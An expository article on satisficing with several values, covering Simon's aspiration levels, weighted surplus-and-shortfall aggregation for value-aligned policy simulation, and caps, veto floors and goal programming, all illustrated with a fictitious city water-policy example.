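# Satisficing across several values: aspiration levels, importance weights and the contrast with utility maximisation

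## Background: choosing a good-enough option when values conflict

Satisficing means setting a standard, looking through the available options until one meets it, and taking that one, even though a better one may exist. The American economist and political scientist Herbert Simon introduced the word, a blend of "satisfy" and "suffice", in 1956. Economists usually contrast it with maximising, which means ranking all the options and picking the top one. Both approaches are easy to state for someone who cares about only one thing, such as the price of a house. Someone with several values has to decide what "best" or "good enough" means across all of them.

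### A choice with no best option

Someone has four job offers and cares about salary, pleasant work and climate. She scores each offer from 0 to 10 on each count.

| Job | Salary | Pleasant work | Climate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 9 | 4 |
| B | 6 | 6 | 7 |
| C | 5 | 7 | 9 |
| D | 6 | 5 | 6 |

Each job is an *option*, one of the courses of action or resulting states of the world that she is judging. Salary, pleasant work and climate are her *values*, the things she cares about and can score separately (also called criteria, attributes or objectives in parts of the literature). An option's *fulfilment* of a value is its score for how far it realises that value.

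She can drop job D because job B pays the same and offers better work and a better climate. An option is *dominated* when another available option is at least as good on every value and better on at least one. Dropping dominated options doesn't require deciding how much climate matters compared with pay, so it often leaves several options. Here it leaves A, B and C, none of which is best on everything.

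To get further she has to decide whether good pay can make up for bad weather. A rule is *compensatory* if a gain on one value can make up for a loss on another. Adding up the scores is the simplest rule of this kind, and it puts A first with 22 points, ahead of C with 21 and B with 19. But addition counts a point of climate the same as a point of salary. If she counts climate double, C wins with 30 points and A and B tie at 26. She could also refuse to trade, and turn down any job that scores below 5 on climate, whatever it pays.

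### What utility maximisation claims

A utility is a number assigned to an option so that a preferred option always gets a higher number. Under utility maximisation, a person has a complete and consistent ranking of her options and chooses a top-ranked option. The ranking is complete if she can say of any two options that one is better or that they are equally good, and consistent if these judgements don't contradict one another. When an option has several possible outcomes, she multiplies the utility of each outcome by its probability and maximises the sum, called the expected utility.

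In his Nobel lecture, *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations*, Simon (1978) listed what this requires. She has to know every option open to her, know or be able to work out the consequences of each, be certain how she will value those consequences now and later, and have one consistent measure for comparing them, however different they are. The last requirement is the hard one for the job seeker, because comparing A with C depends on it.

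People use the idea of utility maximisation for three different purposes, and an objection to one of them may leave the others untouched.

Economists use utility maximisation to describe behaviour. Milton Friedman gave the best-known defence of this use in 1953. He argued that a theory's assumptions are never realistic, so the test is whether people behave *as if* they maximised, closely enough for the theory to predict well. Simon replied that the predictions economists usually cite do not distinguish maximising from satisficing. For example, demand generally falls as prices rise, but Gary Becker had pointed out in 1962 that this follows from many decision rules, including irrational ones, because a price change alters what people can afford. Simon believed that maximisation was not needed to explain any pattern in aggregate data, though he granted that a conclusive case would take a much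 longer review than he had given.

Utility maximisation can also serve as a norm, a claim about which option a person ought to choose. Evidence about what people do cannot refute the norm. One can accept that most job seekers take the first decent offer and still hold that they should have taken a better one if they could. Philosophers dispute whether knowingly passing over a better option can be rational.

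The remaining use of maximisation is as a procedure for computing the best option. Even when a best option exists and would be the right choice, there may be no feasible way to calculate it. In Simon's example, a factory with fluctuating orders can keep production and employment steady if it pays to hold stocks, but finding the best balance of costs is often too large a computation. He and his co-workers assumed that all the costs were quadratic (rising with the square of the quantity). The optimal rule then becomes a simple linear formula, and the firm needs to know only the expected level of future sales, not the whole range of possibilities. Because the rule is optimal only under simplified assumptions, it is at best satisfactory in the real world. A satisficer may well do some maximising, then. Simon argued that one can satisfice either by finding the optimum for a simplified world or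 by finding a satisfactory solution for a more realistic one, and that neither approach is always better.

### Simon's model of 1955 and its sequel

Simon's model of satisficing predates the term. In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), he set out to replace the all-knowing chooser of economic theory with one that has the limited information and computing power of living creatures. He later called this programme bounded rationality. He saw no evidence that people facing complex choices do, or could do, the calculations that maximisation requires. He also acknowledged that his own alternative rested on "casual empiricism" rather than systematic data.

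Simon's first simplification concerns the payoff, his term for the value a person places on an outcome. The payoff takes only two values, 1 for satisfactory and 0 for unsatisfactory, instead of varying along a fine scale. A man selling his house might treat $15,000 as the dividing line. Simon called this line the *aspiration level*, a term he took from psychology.

Simon himself raised the obvious objection that the two-value scale seems to leave out something that matters. It rates offers of $16,000 and $25,000 both as satisfactory, yet any sensible seller prefers the second. He gave two answers. First, the offers may arrive one at a time, so that the seller has to accept or refuse each before seeing the next. Second, two values may approximate a finer scale fairly well if extra money adds little satisfaction beyond a certain point. Neither answer covers a seller who has both offers at once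 and would gladly take the extra money, and Simon offered them only for the situations they fit.

The other half of the model is search. The person first picks out some satisfactory outcomes, then looks for an option that is sure to lead to one of them. This saves effort because she investigates only the options that look promising, and only far enough to see whether they are satisfactory. Simon tried this on two middle-game chess positions. Eight further moves by each side allow about 10²⁴ legal continuations. He roughly estimated that he had to examine fewer than 100 lines of play when he looked only for moves that led to clearly winning positions. When options come up one at a time, the person takes the first satisfactory one and stops searching.

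Nothing so far guarantees that a satisfactory option exists, or that there is only one. Simon dealt with this by letting the aspiration level rise when satisfactory options are easy to find and fall when they are scarce. A person who finds nothing can also widen the range of options she considers, and the more persistent she is, the more she will do this before lowering her aspiration level. The choice depends on the order in which options turn up, so two people with the same standards can end up in different jobs because their offers arrived in a different order.

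Simon had promised a sequel on the environment in which choices take place, and it appeared in 1956, using the word "satisficing". Miłkowski (2016) observed in *Models of Environment* that the structure of the environment was one of the most important factors in Simon's account of bounded rationality. Simon recalled the 1956 model as a maze, in a passage quoted in Club Troppo's *A short story by Herbert Simon* (2020). In the maze, a simple organism with very little capacity for thought survives by satisficing, which means finding a path that meets each of its needs at some specified level.

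Whether a simple rule is good enough depends on where the creature uses it. Suppose, for illustration, that one junction in 100 holds food and the creature can pass 500 junctions before it starves. If it wanders at random, the chance that it finds nothing is 0.99^500, or about 0.7%, so it needs no map or plan. If only one junction in 1,000 holds food, the same creature wandering the same way starves about 61% of the time.

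### Two research traditions

Writers after Simon used "satisficing" in several senses, the loosest of which covers any decision that does not involve optimising. *Satisficing* (Artinger, Gigerenzer and Jacobs, 2022) surveyed more than sixty years of this work and sorted it into two largely separate traditions. Both use aspiration levels and go back to Simon's 1955 paper, but they assume different kinds of situation.

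One tradition studies satisficing under *risk*, where the person has a complete list of options and possible outcomes and knows the probabilities, or at least the distribution from which new options will come. In such situations the person can calculate a best policy, as Simon did for the house sale in an appendix. The seller should refuse any offer below the price he can expect to get if he refuses today and chooses well from tomorrow on. He takes the first offer above this minimum, as a satisficer would, but he sets the minimum by maximising his expected price. Suppose one offer arrives each day, equally likely to lie anywhere between $10,000 and $20,000, and the house must be sold by the third day. On the third day he takes whatever comes, which is $15,000 on average, so on the second day he should refuse anything under $15,000. Half of the second day's offers will be above $15,000, with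 an average of $17,500. If he gets one of the others, he waits for the last day's offer, which averages $15,000. His expected price from the second day on is therefore $16,250, and that is his minimum for the first day.

Other models in this tradition leave out search and change the utility function. In Karl Borch's 1968 model, a decision maker tries to minimise the probability of bankruptcy. This is the same as maximising the expected value of Simon's two-value payoff, with 1 for staying solvent and 0 for bankruptcy.

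The other tradition starts from situations in which nobody can calculate the best policy. The problem may be intractable, as chess is, with about 10¹²⁰ possible games. Or it may involve what Artinger and colleagues call *uncertainty*, where the person cannot list all the possible outcomes or their probabilities. Their example is planning a picnic, which they take from the statistician Leonard Savage. Researchers in this tradition mostly observe the rules of thumb that experienced people use, then test them against more complex methods on the same task. Simon belongs to this tradition too, since he remarked that his optimal seller needs virtually complete information about future offers, and that a real seller will start with a high price, see what offers come in and adjust.

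How well satisficing performs depends on the situation. Artinger and colleagues found that under risk it typically does worse than optimising, and researchers tend to model it as a departure from rational choice. Under uncertainty or intractability, it can do as well as far more elaborate methods, and sometimes better. These findings are compatible because only under risk is there a known optimum to fall short of. Gigerenzer, a co-author of the survey, is a leading figure in research on satisficing under uncertainty, so the survey is not an outside assessment. Still, its main distinction is hard to dispute, because Simon made much the same one when he compared a seller who knows the distribution of offers with one who does not.

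### When every value has to pass

The house-price example doesn't solve the job seeker's problem, because a price is a single number and a job offer has to be judged on several values. Simon briefly discussed cases like this, where the payoff is a list of scores with no agreed way of adding them up. He considered three kinds: a group whose members want different things, an action with several possible consequences, and one person pursuing values that "do not have a common denominator". His example of the last kind was someone comparing two jobs by salary, climate, pleasantness of work and prestige.

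His rule is to set an aspiration level for each component and to call an option satisfactory only if it reaches all of them. If *Vᵢ* is the option's fulfilment of value *i* and *kᵢ* is the aspiration level for that value, the option passes when *Vᵢ* ≥ *kᵢ* for every *i*. Suppose the job seeker sets her levels at 6 for salary, 6 for pleasant work and 5 for climate. Job B passes, scoring exactly 6 on both salary and work. Job A fails because it is one point short on climate, and job C fails because it is one point short on salary.

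This test is attractive because she never has to say how much sunshine a pay rise is worth. Each value has its own scale and aspiration level, and, as Artinger and colleagues pointed out, the rule works even for things that cannot readily be compared. But the rule is not compensatory, so although Job A is three points above her aspiration level on both salary and work, this cannot make up for its being one point short on climate. If she cares a great deal about her work and only slightly about the weather, she may well think she should take Job A anyway.

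Moving the aspiration levels does not solve this. If she lowers the level for climate to 4, job A passes, but so would a job with scores of 6, 6 and 4, which job B dominates. She wants to excuse the poor climate because the rest of the job is so good, and a separate aspiration level for each value cannot express that. A rule that allowed for this would have to measure how far each score lies above or below its aspiration level and weight each value by its importance. Simon did not take that step. He held that people in general do not have "a set of weights for comparing the components of a multiple pay-off", and he counted this among the limitations that made his simpler models worth having.

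## The aggregation rule, step by step

Simon's job seeker tests each value separately and has no way to weigh good pay against bad weather. Noriega and Plaza (2022), in *The Use of Agent-based Simulation of Public Policy Design*, sketched a rule that allows such trade-offs. They want to design autonomous software that acts in line with human values. They suggest studying the problem in public policy first, because officials already have to decide which values a policy should serve, and a computer can simulate a policy's effects before anyone adopts it. Their example is household water use in a medium-sized city, where the city has to judge whether the simulated outcome serves its values well enough.

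### From a drawing to a formula

For each value, Noriega and Plaza set a threshold, which they also call an aspiration level, such as a 15% cut in domestic water use over five years. They then need a way to rate outcomes as better or worse on that value, and a way to combine the ratings for all the values.

The paper draws the combination with one column per value. In each column, a dark line marks the aspiration level, the width shows the value's relative importance, and coloured cells show how far the outcome fulfils the value. A last column shows the combined satisfaction. In the example shown, the outcome falls short of the aspiration levels for the second and third values. The paper still calls the outcome "effectively aligned" with the whole set of values, because satisfaction with most of them compensates for dissatisfaction with two less important ones.

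Noriega and Plaza give no formula for the last column, and their drawing and caption fit more than one. One reading compares areas. The coloured area above a line is the value's importance, shown by the column's width, times its surplus, the amount by which fulfilment exceeds the aspiration level. The empty area below a line is importance times shortfall. On this reading, an outcome is good enough if the areas above the lines add up to at least as much as the areas below them. "Most values" could also mean a simple count of the values that reach their line, but then the widths of the columns would make no difference.

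*Addressing the Value Alignment Problem through Online Institutions* (Noriega, Verhagen and colleagues, 2023) describes part of the same idea in words. It covers online services such as Uber, in which software sets and enforces the rules for everyone taking part. Its seventh design heuristic (rule of thumb) concerns aspiration levels. Designers break each value down into goals, and for each goal they choose a function that scores every possible state of the world. The goal's aspiration level separates positive scores from negative ones. The go​al scores then combine into a score for the value, which has its own aspiration level.

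The heuristic supports measuring each score by how far it is above or below the aspiration level. It also means that some trade-offs occur within a value, before anyone compares one value with another. Suppose that sustainability consists of two goals, lower household use and fewer leaks from the mains. Each has an aspiration level of 60, and so does sustainability as a whole. If the city averages the two, a policy that scores 90 on household use and 30 on leaks gets 60 for sustainability. It has no shortfall on that value, even though its score on leaks is 30 points below the aspiration level. Noriega and colleagues do not prescribe averaging or any other form of aggregation, and leave the choice to the people who own, build and use the system.

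The areas in the drawing translate directly into a formula. Let *xᵢ* be an option's fulfilment of value *i*, *aᵢ* the aspiration level for that value and *wᵢ* its importance weight. (Fulfilment and aspiration level are the *Vᵢ* and *kᵢ* of Simon's rule.) The aggregate score *S* is

*S* = *w₁*(*x₁* − *a₁*) + *w₂*(*x₂* − *a₂*) + … + *wₙ*(*xₙ* − *aₙ*)

and the option is good enough if *S* ≥ 0.

This solves the job seeker's problem with job A, which has a surplus of 3 on each of salary and work and a shortfall of 1 on climate. If salary and work have equal weights, job A passes unless climate weighs more than six times as much as either. The job with scores of 6, 6 and 4 has no surplus to make up for the same shortfall, so it fails whenever climate has any weight.

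### The scores and what they assume

Suppose a city council is considering four water policies. Tariff means charging much more for water at peak hours and spending the proceeds on better water treatment. Subsidy helps households buy water-saving appliances, Rationing limits each household to a fixed daily amount, and No change leaves everything as it is. The council scores each policy from 0 to 100 on each of the four values it cares about. All the numbers are fictitious.

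| | Sustainability | Health | Affordability | Convenience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Importance weight | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Aspiration level | 60 | 70 | 50 | 40 |
| Tariff | 80 | 85 | 45 | 20 |
| Subsidy | 62 | 72 | 52 | 42 |
| Rationing | 100 | 50 | 40 | 30 |
| No change | 40 | 75 | 70 | 60 |

To fill in such a table, the council has to score fulfilment. Nobody can measure sustainability directly, so the council needs a measurable indicator of it. Suppose it uses the percentage cut in household water use and gives four points for each percentage point, up to a cut of 25%. Noriega and Plaza's target of 15% scores 60, which is the council's aspiration level. The no-change option scores 40, because water use falls by 10% anyway as households replace their old appliances.

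In a doctoral thesis on simulating public policies, Perello warned that a missing or mistaken indicator leads to biased assessments. He also warned that officials can come to treat an indicator as the goal itself, for example by pursuing gross domestic product instead of the well-being that economic growth should bring. Here, a council that looks only at household water use would give a policy no credit for mending leaks in the mains.

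Fulfilment sometimes falls as the measured quantity increases. *Design heuristics for ethical online institutions*, by Noriega, Verhagen and colleagues, gives the example of a railway company that wants 60% to 80% of the seats in a carriage filled. Fuller carriages bring in more money but make the journey less comfortable, so the company's fulfilment score would have to rise with the number of passengers and then fall.

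The next step is to subtract the aspiration level from the score. This requires more than a ranking of outcomes, because equal differences in score must represent equal differences in fulfilment everywhere on the scale. For the council, going from a 10% cut to a 12.5% cut must be worth as much as going from 20% to 22.5%, since each adds ten points. The railway company could instead use what Noriega and colleagues describe as a minimal form of measurement, with labels such as "unacceptable", "undesirable", "satisfactory" and "very satisfactory". Labels can show whether a value has reached its aspiration level, which is all that Simon's rule requires, but not how far above or below that level it is.

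Subtraction, however, does not require a natural zero, so the council doesn't have to know what a complete absence of health would be. If it added 10 to every health score and to the aspiration level for health, each surplus and shortfall would stay the same.

Multiplying by the importance weights then puts the surpluses and shortfalls into a common unit. With weights of 0.4 and 0.1, one point of sustainability makes up for four points of convenience. The weights thus set a rate of exchange between the two scales, so calling sustainability four times as important as convenience means little unless one knows what a point on each scale represents. If the council scored convenience from 0 to 10 instead of 0 to 100, each point would represent ten times as much convenience, and its weight would have to rise from 0.1 to 1 to keep the verdicts the same.

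Only the ratios between the weights affect the verdicts, since doubling all the weights would double every aggregate score without changing its sign. Making the weights add up to 1 is convenient because *S* is then the weighted average of an option's distances from its aspiration levels. A score of +2 means that the option is, on this average, two points above those levels.

When we add up the results, we also assume that the values don't interact, so that ten extra points of health are worth the same whether water is cheap or expensive. A council might reasonably disagree if it thought that better water does little for the health of families who can't afford it.

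The other assumption is that the values are commensurable, meaning that they share a common measure. Perello-Moragues and Noriega have changed their position on this. Their earlier paper, *Using Agent-Based Simulation to understand the role of values in policy-making*, took values to be incommensurable. It noted that people usually rank values by importance, and did not commit to any way of aggregating them. *A Playground for the Value Alignment Problem* (2019) then adopted commensurability as an assumption that makes policy simulations easier to explore, though it called the assumption non-essential.

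Perello's thesis defends the assumption by arguing that people resolve conflicts between values every day, so their values must be at least "cognitively commensurable", whatever philosophers conclude about an objective measure. But people can make decisions without a rate of exchange between values. Simon's job seeker does so by checking each value separately, without weights. The thesis itself describes a choice between safety and privacy in which, objectively, a gain in one value cannot cancel a loss in the other. A council that adds up its scores has therefore decided to treat its values as exchangeable.

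The last step is to compare *S* with zero, and a policy passes if *S* ≥ 0. A policy that scored exactly 60, 70, 50 and 40 would have no surpluses or shortfalls, so its *S* would be 0. Passing therefore means that, by the council's weights, a policy is at least as good as one that only just satisfies every value. A stricter council could require a margin, such as *S* ≥ 5, but it would need a reason for the extra five points.

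### Which policies pass

Multiplying each surplus and shortfall by its weight gives the following results.

| | Sustainability | Health | Affordability | Convenience | *S* | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tariff | +8.0 | +4.5 | −1.0 | −2.0 | +9.5 | good enough |
| Subsidy | +0.8 | +0.6 | +0.4 | +0.2 | +2.0 | good enough |
| Rationing | +16.0 | −6.0 | −2.0 | −1.0 | +7.0 | good enough |
| No change | −8.0 | +1.5 | +4.0 | +2.0 | −0.5 | not good enough |

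Tariff is the kind of case Noriega and Plaza illustrated. It does well on the two most important values and falls short on the other two. Its 20-point shortfall on convenience is as large as its surplus on sustainability but counts only a quarter as much. The surpluses add 12.5 in total and the shortfalls subtract 3, so the verdict is not close. Tariff would fail under Simon's rule because it misses two aspiration levels.

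The same arithmetic allows much larger sacrifices. If Tariff scored 0 for affordability instead of 45, its aggregate score would still be +0.5. The council would have to call the policy good enough even though 0 is the lowest possible affordability score on its own scale.

No change has surpluses on three of the four values, adding up to 45 unweighted points against a single shortfall of 20. A count of satisfied values or an unweighted sum would favour it. It fails because the shortfall is on sustainability, where 20 points subtract 8 after weighting, while the three surpluses add only 7.5. The council can also use this breakdown to see what to work on. In *Design heuristics*, Noriega and colleagues recommend using an aggregation function in this way, to help identify the values responsible when the overall result is not good enough.

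No change fails by a very small margin, though. Suppose a second official ranks the four policies in the same order on sustainability but gives No change 42 instead of 40. Its shortfall shrinks to 18 points, its aggregate score rises to +0.3, and it passes. The two officials reach opposite verdicts despite ranking the policies identically, so the rule needs more than a ranking. Two points on the council's scale correspond to half a percentage point of water use, and few forecasts are that accurate, so the council would do better to treat No change as borderline.

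Rationing is harder to accept. It misses three of its four aspiration levels, and its score for health, the second most important value, is 20 points too low. It passes because its surplus of 40 points on sustainability adds 16, while the three shortfalls subtract only 9. With the other scores unchanged, health could fall from 50 to about 27 before Rationing failed. In the drawing, by contrast, most values reached their aspiration levels and the shortfalls were on less important ones, but the formula requires neither.

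Giving health more weight may not answer an objection to Rationing. If the council swapped the weights of health and sustainability, so that health counted 0.4 and sustainability 0.3, the aggregate score for Rationing would fall from +7 to +1, but the policy would still pass. No change would then pass too, with +2. A still larger weight on health would eventually exclude Rationing, but the objector may not think that health is more important than that in general. They may think that beyond some point extra water savings should not make up for poor health, or that health this bad should rule a policy out whatever else it achieves. A fixed weight for each value cannot express either objection. The first requires a cap on how much surplus earns credit, and the second requires a veto floor.

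The Barcelona researchers also use more than scores. *Four Settings and a Proposal*, by Noriega and Plaza, describes two compatible ways to represent a value in a system such as city traffic control. One uses indicators with targets, much like fulfilment scores and aspiration levels. The other uses critical states, which are conditions that must always hold or must never occur, such as a complete traffic deadlock. In a thesis, Perello likewise accepts that some actions may be unacceptable under any circumstances, even if a simulation shows good effects. A council that accepted such limits could keep the sum for most purposes and still refuse Rationing.

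### Choosing among acceptable policies

The acceptable set contains every available option that reaches the required level, here Tariff, Subsidy and Rationing. The council can adopt only one of them, and the condition *S* ≥ 0 does not determine which. Perello-Moragues and Noriega separate these two questions in *A Playground for the Value Alignment Problem*, using one convention to determine how far a state of the world satisfies a set of values and another to compare two states.

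Whether a policy is good enough depends only on its own scores and the council's weights and aspiration levels. The council can therefore judge Subsidy before anyone has thought of Tariff, and Subsidy remains good enough after Tariff appears with a higher score. A maximiser, by contrast, cannot call a policy best without comparing it with the others. Even a dominated option can be good enough. For example, a second subsidy scheme with scores of 61, 71, 51 and 41 would be worse than Subsidy on every value but would still pass, with an aggregate score of +1.

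The council could choose the policy with the highest aggregate score, which is Tariff. It would then be using *S* to rank policies as well as to screen them, and the ranking would match the one from weighted-sum utility. Noriega and Plaza allow for this, since they describe the assessment as "a multi-objective optimisation process of sorts". In *Design heuristics*, too, the aggregation function both measures overall satisfaction and determines whether the result is good enough.

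If the council considers policies one at a time, it could instead take the first that passes, as Simon's house seller does with offers. A council that started with Rationing would adopt it without considering the other two. Dropping dominated options would not narrow the choice, because each of the three policies does better than the others on at least one value.

Another option is to consider what the scores leave out. Noriega and Plaza propose three assessments of a policy. Effectiveness is how well the policy serves the agreed values, which the aggregate score measures. Adequacy concerns the means, including their costs and side effects, so it can distinguish between two policies that are about equally effective. Acceptability depends on whether the people affected find the policy in line with their own values, which may differ from the council's.

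Acceptability could change the council's choice. A low-income household might share the council's scores and aspiration levels but give sustainability a weight of 0.1, health 0.2, affordability 0.5 and convenience 0.2. For this household, Tariff has an aggregate score of −1.5 and Rationing −7, so neither is good enough. Subsidy still scores +2, as it would under any weights, because it exceeds every aspiration level by two points. It therefore passes for anyone who accepts the council's scores and aspiration levels. The council may prefer it for that reason, even though it has the lowest aggregate score of the three policies that passed under the council's weights.

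## How surpluses and shortfalls are scored

The aggregate score *S* counts every point of surplus in full, which is why Rationing passed despite missing three aspiration levels. A council that objects to this outcome can keep its weights and change the scoring function, the formula that turns surpluses and shortfalls into a result. This function determines how far good results on some values can offset poor results on others.

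### Capping the surplus

A cap is an upper limit on the surplus for which a value earns credit. With a cap of *c* points, the formula becomes

*S* = *w₁* · min(*x₁* − *a₁*, *c*) + … + *wₙ* · min(*xₙ* − *aₙ*, *c*)

where min stands for the smaller of the two numbers in brackets. Shortfalls are negative, so they always lie below the cap and count in full. With a cap of 10 points, the water policies score as follows.

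| | Sustainability | Health | Affordability | Convenience | *S* | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tariff | +4.0 | +3.0 | −1.0 | −2.0 | +4.0 | good enough |
| Subsidy | +0.8 | +0.6 | +0.4 | +0.2 | +2.0 | good enough |
| Rationing | +4.0 | −6.0 | −2.0 | −1.0 | −5.0 | not good enough |
| No change | −8.0 | +1.5 | +2.0 | +1.0 | −3.5 | not good enough |

Rationing now fails because its sustainability score counts only up to 70, which corresponds to a 17.5% cut in household water use. Its surplus therefore adds 4 instead of 16 and no longer covers the 9 points of shortfall. The version of Tariff that scored 0 for affordability passed before with +0.5, but the cap lowers it to −5, so it fails too.

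The verdicts hardly depend on setting the cap at 10. Tariff passes with any cap of about 4.3 or more, and Rationing fails with any cap below 22.5. Subsidy passes and No change fails whatever the cap. A cap of zero would restore Simon's rule, because surpluses would add nothing to the total and any shortfall would make it negative.

A cap limits the total credit a policy can earn, but it does not prevent a low score on any particular value. A policy that scores 70 for sustainability, 60 for affordability and 50 for convenience earns the maximum credit on all three, 7 points altogether, which is enough to offset a health score of 47. Low scores are even easier to offset on values with little weight, since the lowest possible score for convenience subtracts only 4 points.

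The capped score also ignores improvements beyond the cap. If a revised Tariff cut water use by 22.5% instead of 20% and changed nothing else, both versions would score +4. This is harmless if the council only asks whether a policy is good enough, but if it also used the score to choose between policies, it could choose the worse version.

Discounting surpluses avoids such ties, because every improvement still raises the score. Ogryczak and Lahoda (1992), in *Aspiration/Reservation-Based Decision Support*, count results better than the aspiration level at a reduced rate, as part of a more elaborate method. If the council gave half credit for every point of surplus, Tariff would score +3.25, Subsidy +1, Rationing −1 and No change −4.25. The verdicts are the same as with the cap. But a large enough surplus can still offset almost any shortfall; it just has to be larger than it would without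 the discount. With a health score of 54 instead of 50, Rationing would pass again under the half-credit rule but would still fall well short under the cap.

In *Aspiration Based Decision Analysis and Support Part I*, Lewandowski and Wierzbicki (1988) tie the credit for surplus to how strictly a person satisfices. They set her satisfaction at 1 when she reaches all her aspiration levels and at 1 + *β* when every outcome is as good as it can be. If *β* is zero, exceeding the aspiration levels adds nothing to her satisfaction, which they call strict satisficing. By that definition, a council with a cap of 10 satisfices less strictly than Simon's job seeker, because it still gives some credit for surplus.

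### Veto floors

A veto floor answers the other objection to Rationing, that its health score alone should rule it out. The council sets a minimum *fᵢ* for each value it wants to protect, and a policy is good enough only if

*S* ≥ 0 and *xᵢ* ≥ *fᵢ* for every protected value.

With a floor of 60 for health, the council rejects Rationing, which scores 50. The other policies score at least 72, so their verdicts stay the same. The floor doesn't change the other trade-offs, so Tariff can still make up for its poor convenience with cleaner water.

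The weakness of a floor is that a small change in one score can rule out a policy. If engineers improved Rationing until its forecast health score reached 60, its uncapped aggregate score would be +10, the highest of the four policies. If the forecast were 59, the council would have to reject Rationing, even though its aggregate score of +9.7 would still be higher than Tariff's. A floor therefore suits a value with a real limit, such as the amount of clean water a person needs to stay healthy, better than one where the harm grows gradually.

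Floors can also leave no acceptable policy. If the council demanded at least 50 for convenience, only No change would meet the floor, and its aggregate score is negative. Raising all the floors to the aspiration levels would turn the rule into Simon's, since any policy that met them would have no shortfalls.

Some methods soften the veto by using two levels for each value. Lewandowski and Wierzbicki distinguish a *reservation level*, which an option must reach, from an aspiration level, which it should reach if possible. They put both on one scale, with 0 for the reservation level and 1 for the aspiration level, and rate an option by its lowest score on any value. Suppose the council's reservation levels are 45 for sustainability, 60 for health, 40 for affordability and 20 for convenience. Subsidy gets more than 1 because it exceeds every aspiration level. Tariff gets 0 because its convenience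 score equals the reservation level. Rationing gets a negative score because it falls below the reservation level for health, and No change gets one because it falls below the level for sustainability.

A reservation level is less strict than a veto. In the method that Ogryczak and Lahoda describe, the decision maker prefers any option that reaches all the reservation levels to any option that misses one. If no option reaches them all, the method still returns the least bad one, penalising the part of a shortfall below the reservation level at a higher rate than the part above it. A council with strict floors would have nothing to adopt in that case. The better approach depends on whether the council can reject every policy. In water policy, it usually can't, because refusing to act amounts to choosing No change.

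Outranking methods, which the French operations researcher Bernard Roy began to develop in the 1960s, use another kind of veto. They compare options in pairs. One option counts as at least as good as another if it does at least as well on enough of the weighted values and does not fall too far behind on any of them. The veto threshold defines how far is too far. If the council set it at 30 points for health, it could not call Rationing at least as good as Tariff, which scores 35 points more on health. The threshold would not rule out calling Rationing at least as good as Subsidy, which scores only 22 points more. Unlike a floor, this kind of veto depends on the competing option.

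The difference disappears in versions of these methods that compare each option with a fixed profile. If the council used its aspiration levels as the profile and set a veto threshold of 10 points for health, it would reject any policy that scored below 60 on health, as it does with the floor.

### Goal programming

Goal programming gives no credit for surplus and looks for the option with the smallest total shortfall. The American operations researchers Abraham Charnes and William Cooper introduced the name in a 1961 textbook. González-Pachón and Romero recount that the term first appeared in an appendix about linear programmes that have no solution because their requirements contradict one another, not about decision makers with several goals. A linear programme maximises or minimises a weighted sum subject to limits on other weighted sums. A council whose aspiration levels cannot all be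 met faces much the same problem.

In the version with weights, the council minimises

*D* = *w₁* · max(*a₁* − *x₁*, 0) + … + *wₙ* · max(*aₙ* − *xₙ*, 0)

where max stands for the larger of the two numbers, so that a value at or above its aspiration level contributes nothing. Another version handles goals in order of priority instead of weighting them. The weighted shortfalls are 3 for Tariff, 0 for Subsidy, 9 for Rationing and 8 for No change, so Subsidy wins.

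*D* is the capped score with a cap of zero and the sign reversed, but goal programming uses it to rank the policies. Simon's rule would pass Subsidy and reject the other three without distinguishing between them. If the council had to withdraw Subsidy, no policy would pass Simon's rule, while goal programming would recommend Tariff because it has the smallest remaining shortfall. Goal programming always returns an answer, which helps when the aspiration levels are too ambitious. However, the council can't tell from the method whether that answer is good enough unless it also decides how large a shortfall it will accept.

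Goal programming is only partly compensatory. A smaller shortfall on health can make up for a larger one on convenience, but the method ignores Tariff's surpluses on sustainability and health, which are worth 12.5 weighted points. It therefore lacks the kind of compensation that Noriega and Plaza wanted.

Charnes and Cooper's general formula, as Ogryczak and Lahoda set out, has weights for deviations on both sides of the target. If the council penalised surpluses at the same rate as shortfalls, Tariff and No change would each score 15.5, Subsidy 2 and Rationing 25. Penalising surpluses makes sense for the railway company that wants neither empty nor crowded carriages, but not for health, where the council would be penalising a policy for keeping people healthier than it had asked.

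Shortfalls can be combined in ways other than simple addition. Salas-Molina, Rodríguez-Aguilar and Bistaffa (2020), in *Shared value economics*, describe a family of distance measures that raise each weighted deviation to a power *h*, add the results and take the *h*-th root. They measure deviations from the best attainable result on each value, but the same formula works with aspiration levels. When *h* = 1, the measure is the plain sum of the weighted deviations, which favours the highest total achievement. As *h* grows, large deviations count for more, until only the largest matters, which favours balance between the values.

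The power *h* affects the ranking of the two policies with the largest shortfalls. With *h* = 1, No change scores 8 and Rationing scores 9, where lower is better. With *h* = 2, Rationing does better, scoring about 6.4 against 8, because its shortfalls are spread over three values while No change has a single large one. If only the largest shortfall counts, Rationing scores 6 and No change scores 8. A council that uses goal programming to choose between these two has to decide whether one large failure is worse than several smaller ones, which the weights and aspiration levels do not determine.

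### When goal programming picks a dominated option

Suppose the council also considers a larger subsidy, which scores 70 for sustainability and is otherwise identical to Subsidy. The larger subsidy dominates Subsidy, but neither has a shortfall, so both score 0 and the council may pick Subsidy. If the council penalised surpluses as well, it would have to pick Subsidy over the larger subsidy, and a policy that scored exactly 60, 70, 50 and 40 would rank above both.

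The problem could remain even if the council set higher aspiration levels, as an example from Ogryczak and Lahoda shows. A decision maker wants to keep two costs as low as possible. The first cannot fall below 1, and when it is 1 the second can be as low as 2. She sets a target of 0 for the first cost, which is out of reach, and 3 for the second. Goal programming can then return costs of 1 and 3, which miss the first target by as little as possible and meet the second exactly, even though costs of 1 and 2 were available. Dominated solutions can thus appear whenever one target is easy to beat, even if another is out of reach.

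Many researchers have treated this as a fault to detect and repair after the calculation. To test a solution, they look for the greatest total improvement that leaves no value worse off. If there is any, the solution is dominated. Starting from Subsidy, the council would find the larger subsidy, with 8 more points for sustainability. *Goal programming and pareto efficiency* (1996) gives ways of detecting dominated solutions in linear problems and two methods of restoring efficiency, meaning that the final solution is not dominated. *Extensions of Pareto efficiency analysis to integer goal programming* (Tamiz, Mirrazavi and Jones, 1999) extends detection and repair to problems in which some quantities have to be whole numbers.

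Repair may require a further judgement about values. If one package dominated Subsidy by saving more water and another dominated it by costing households less, the council would have to say which improvement it preferred. This is why the two restoration methods of 1996 rely on information about preferences.

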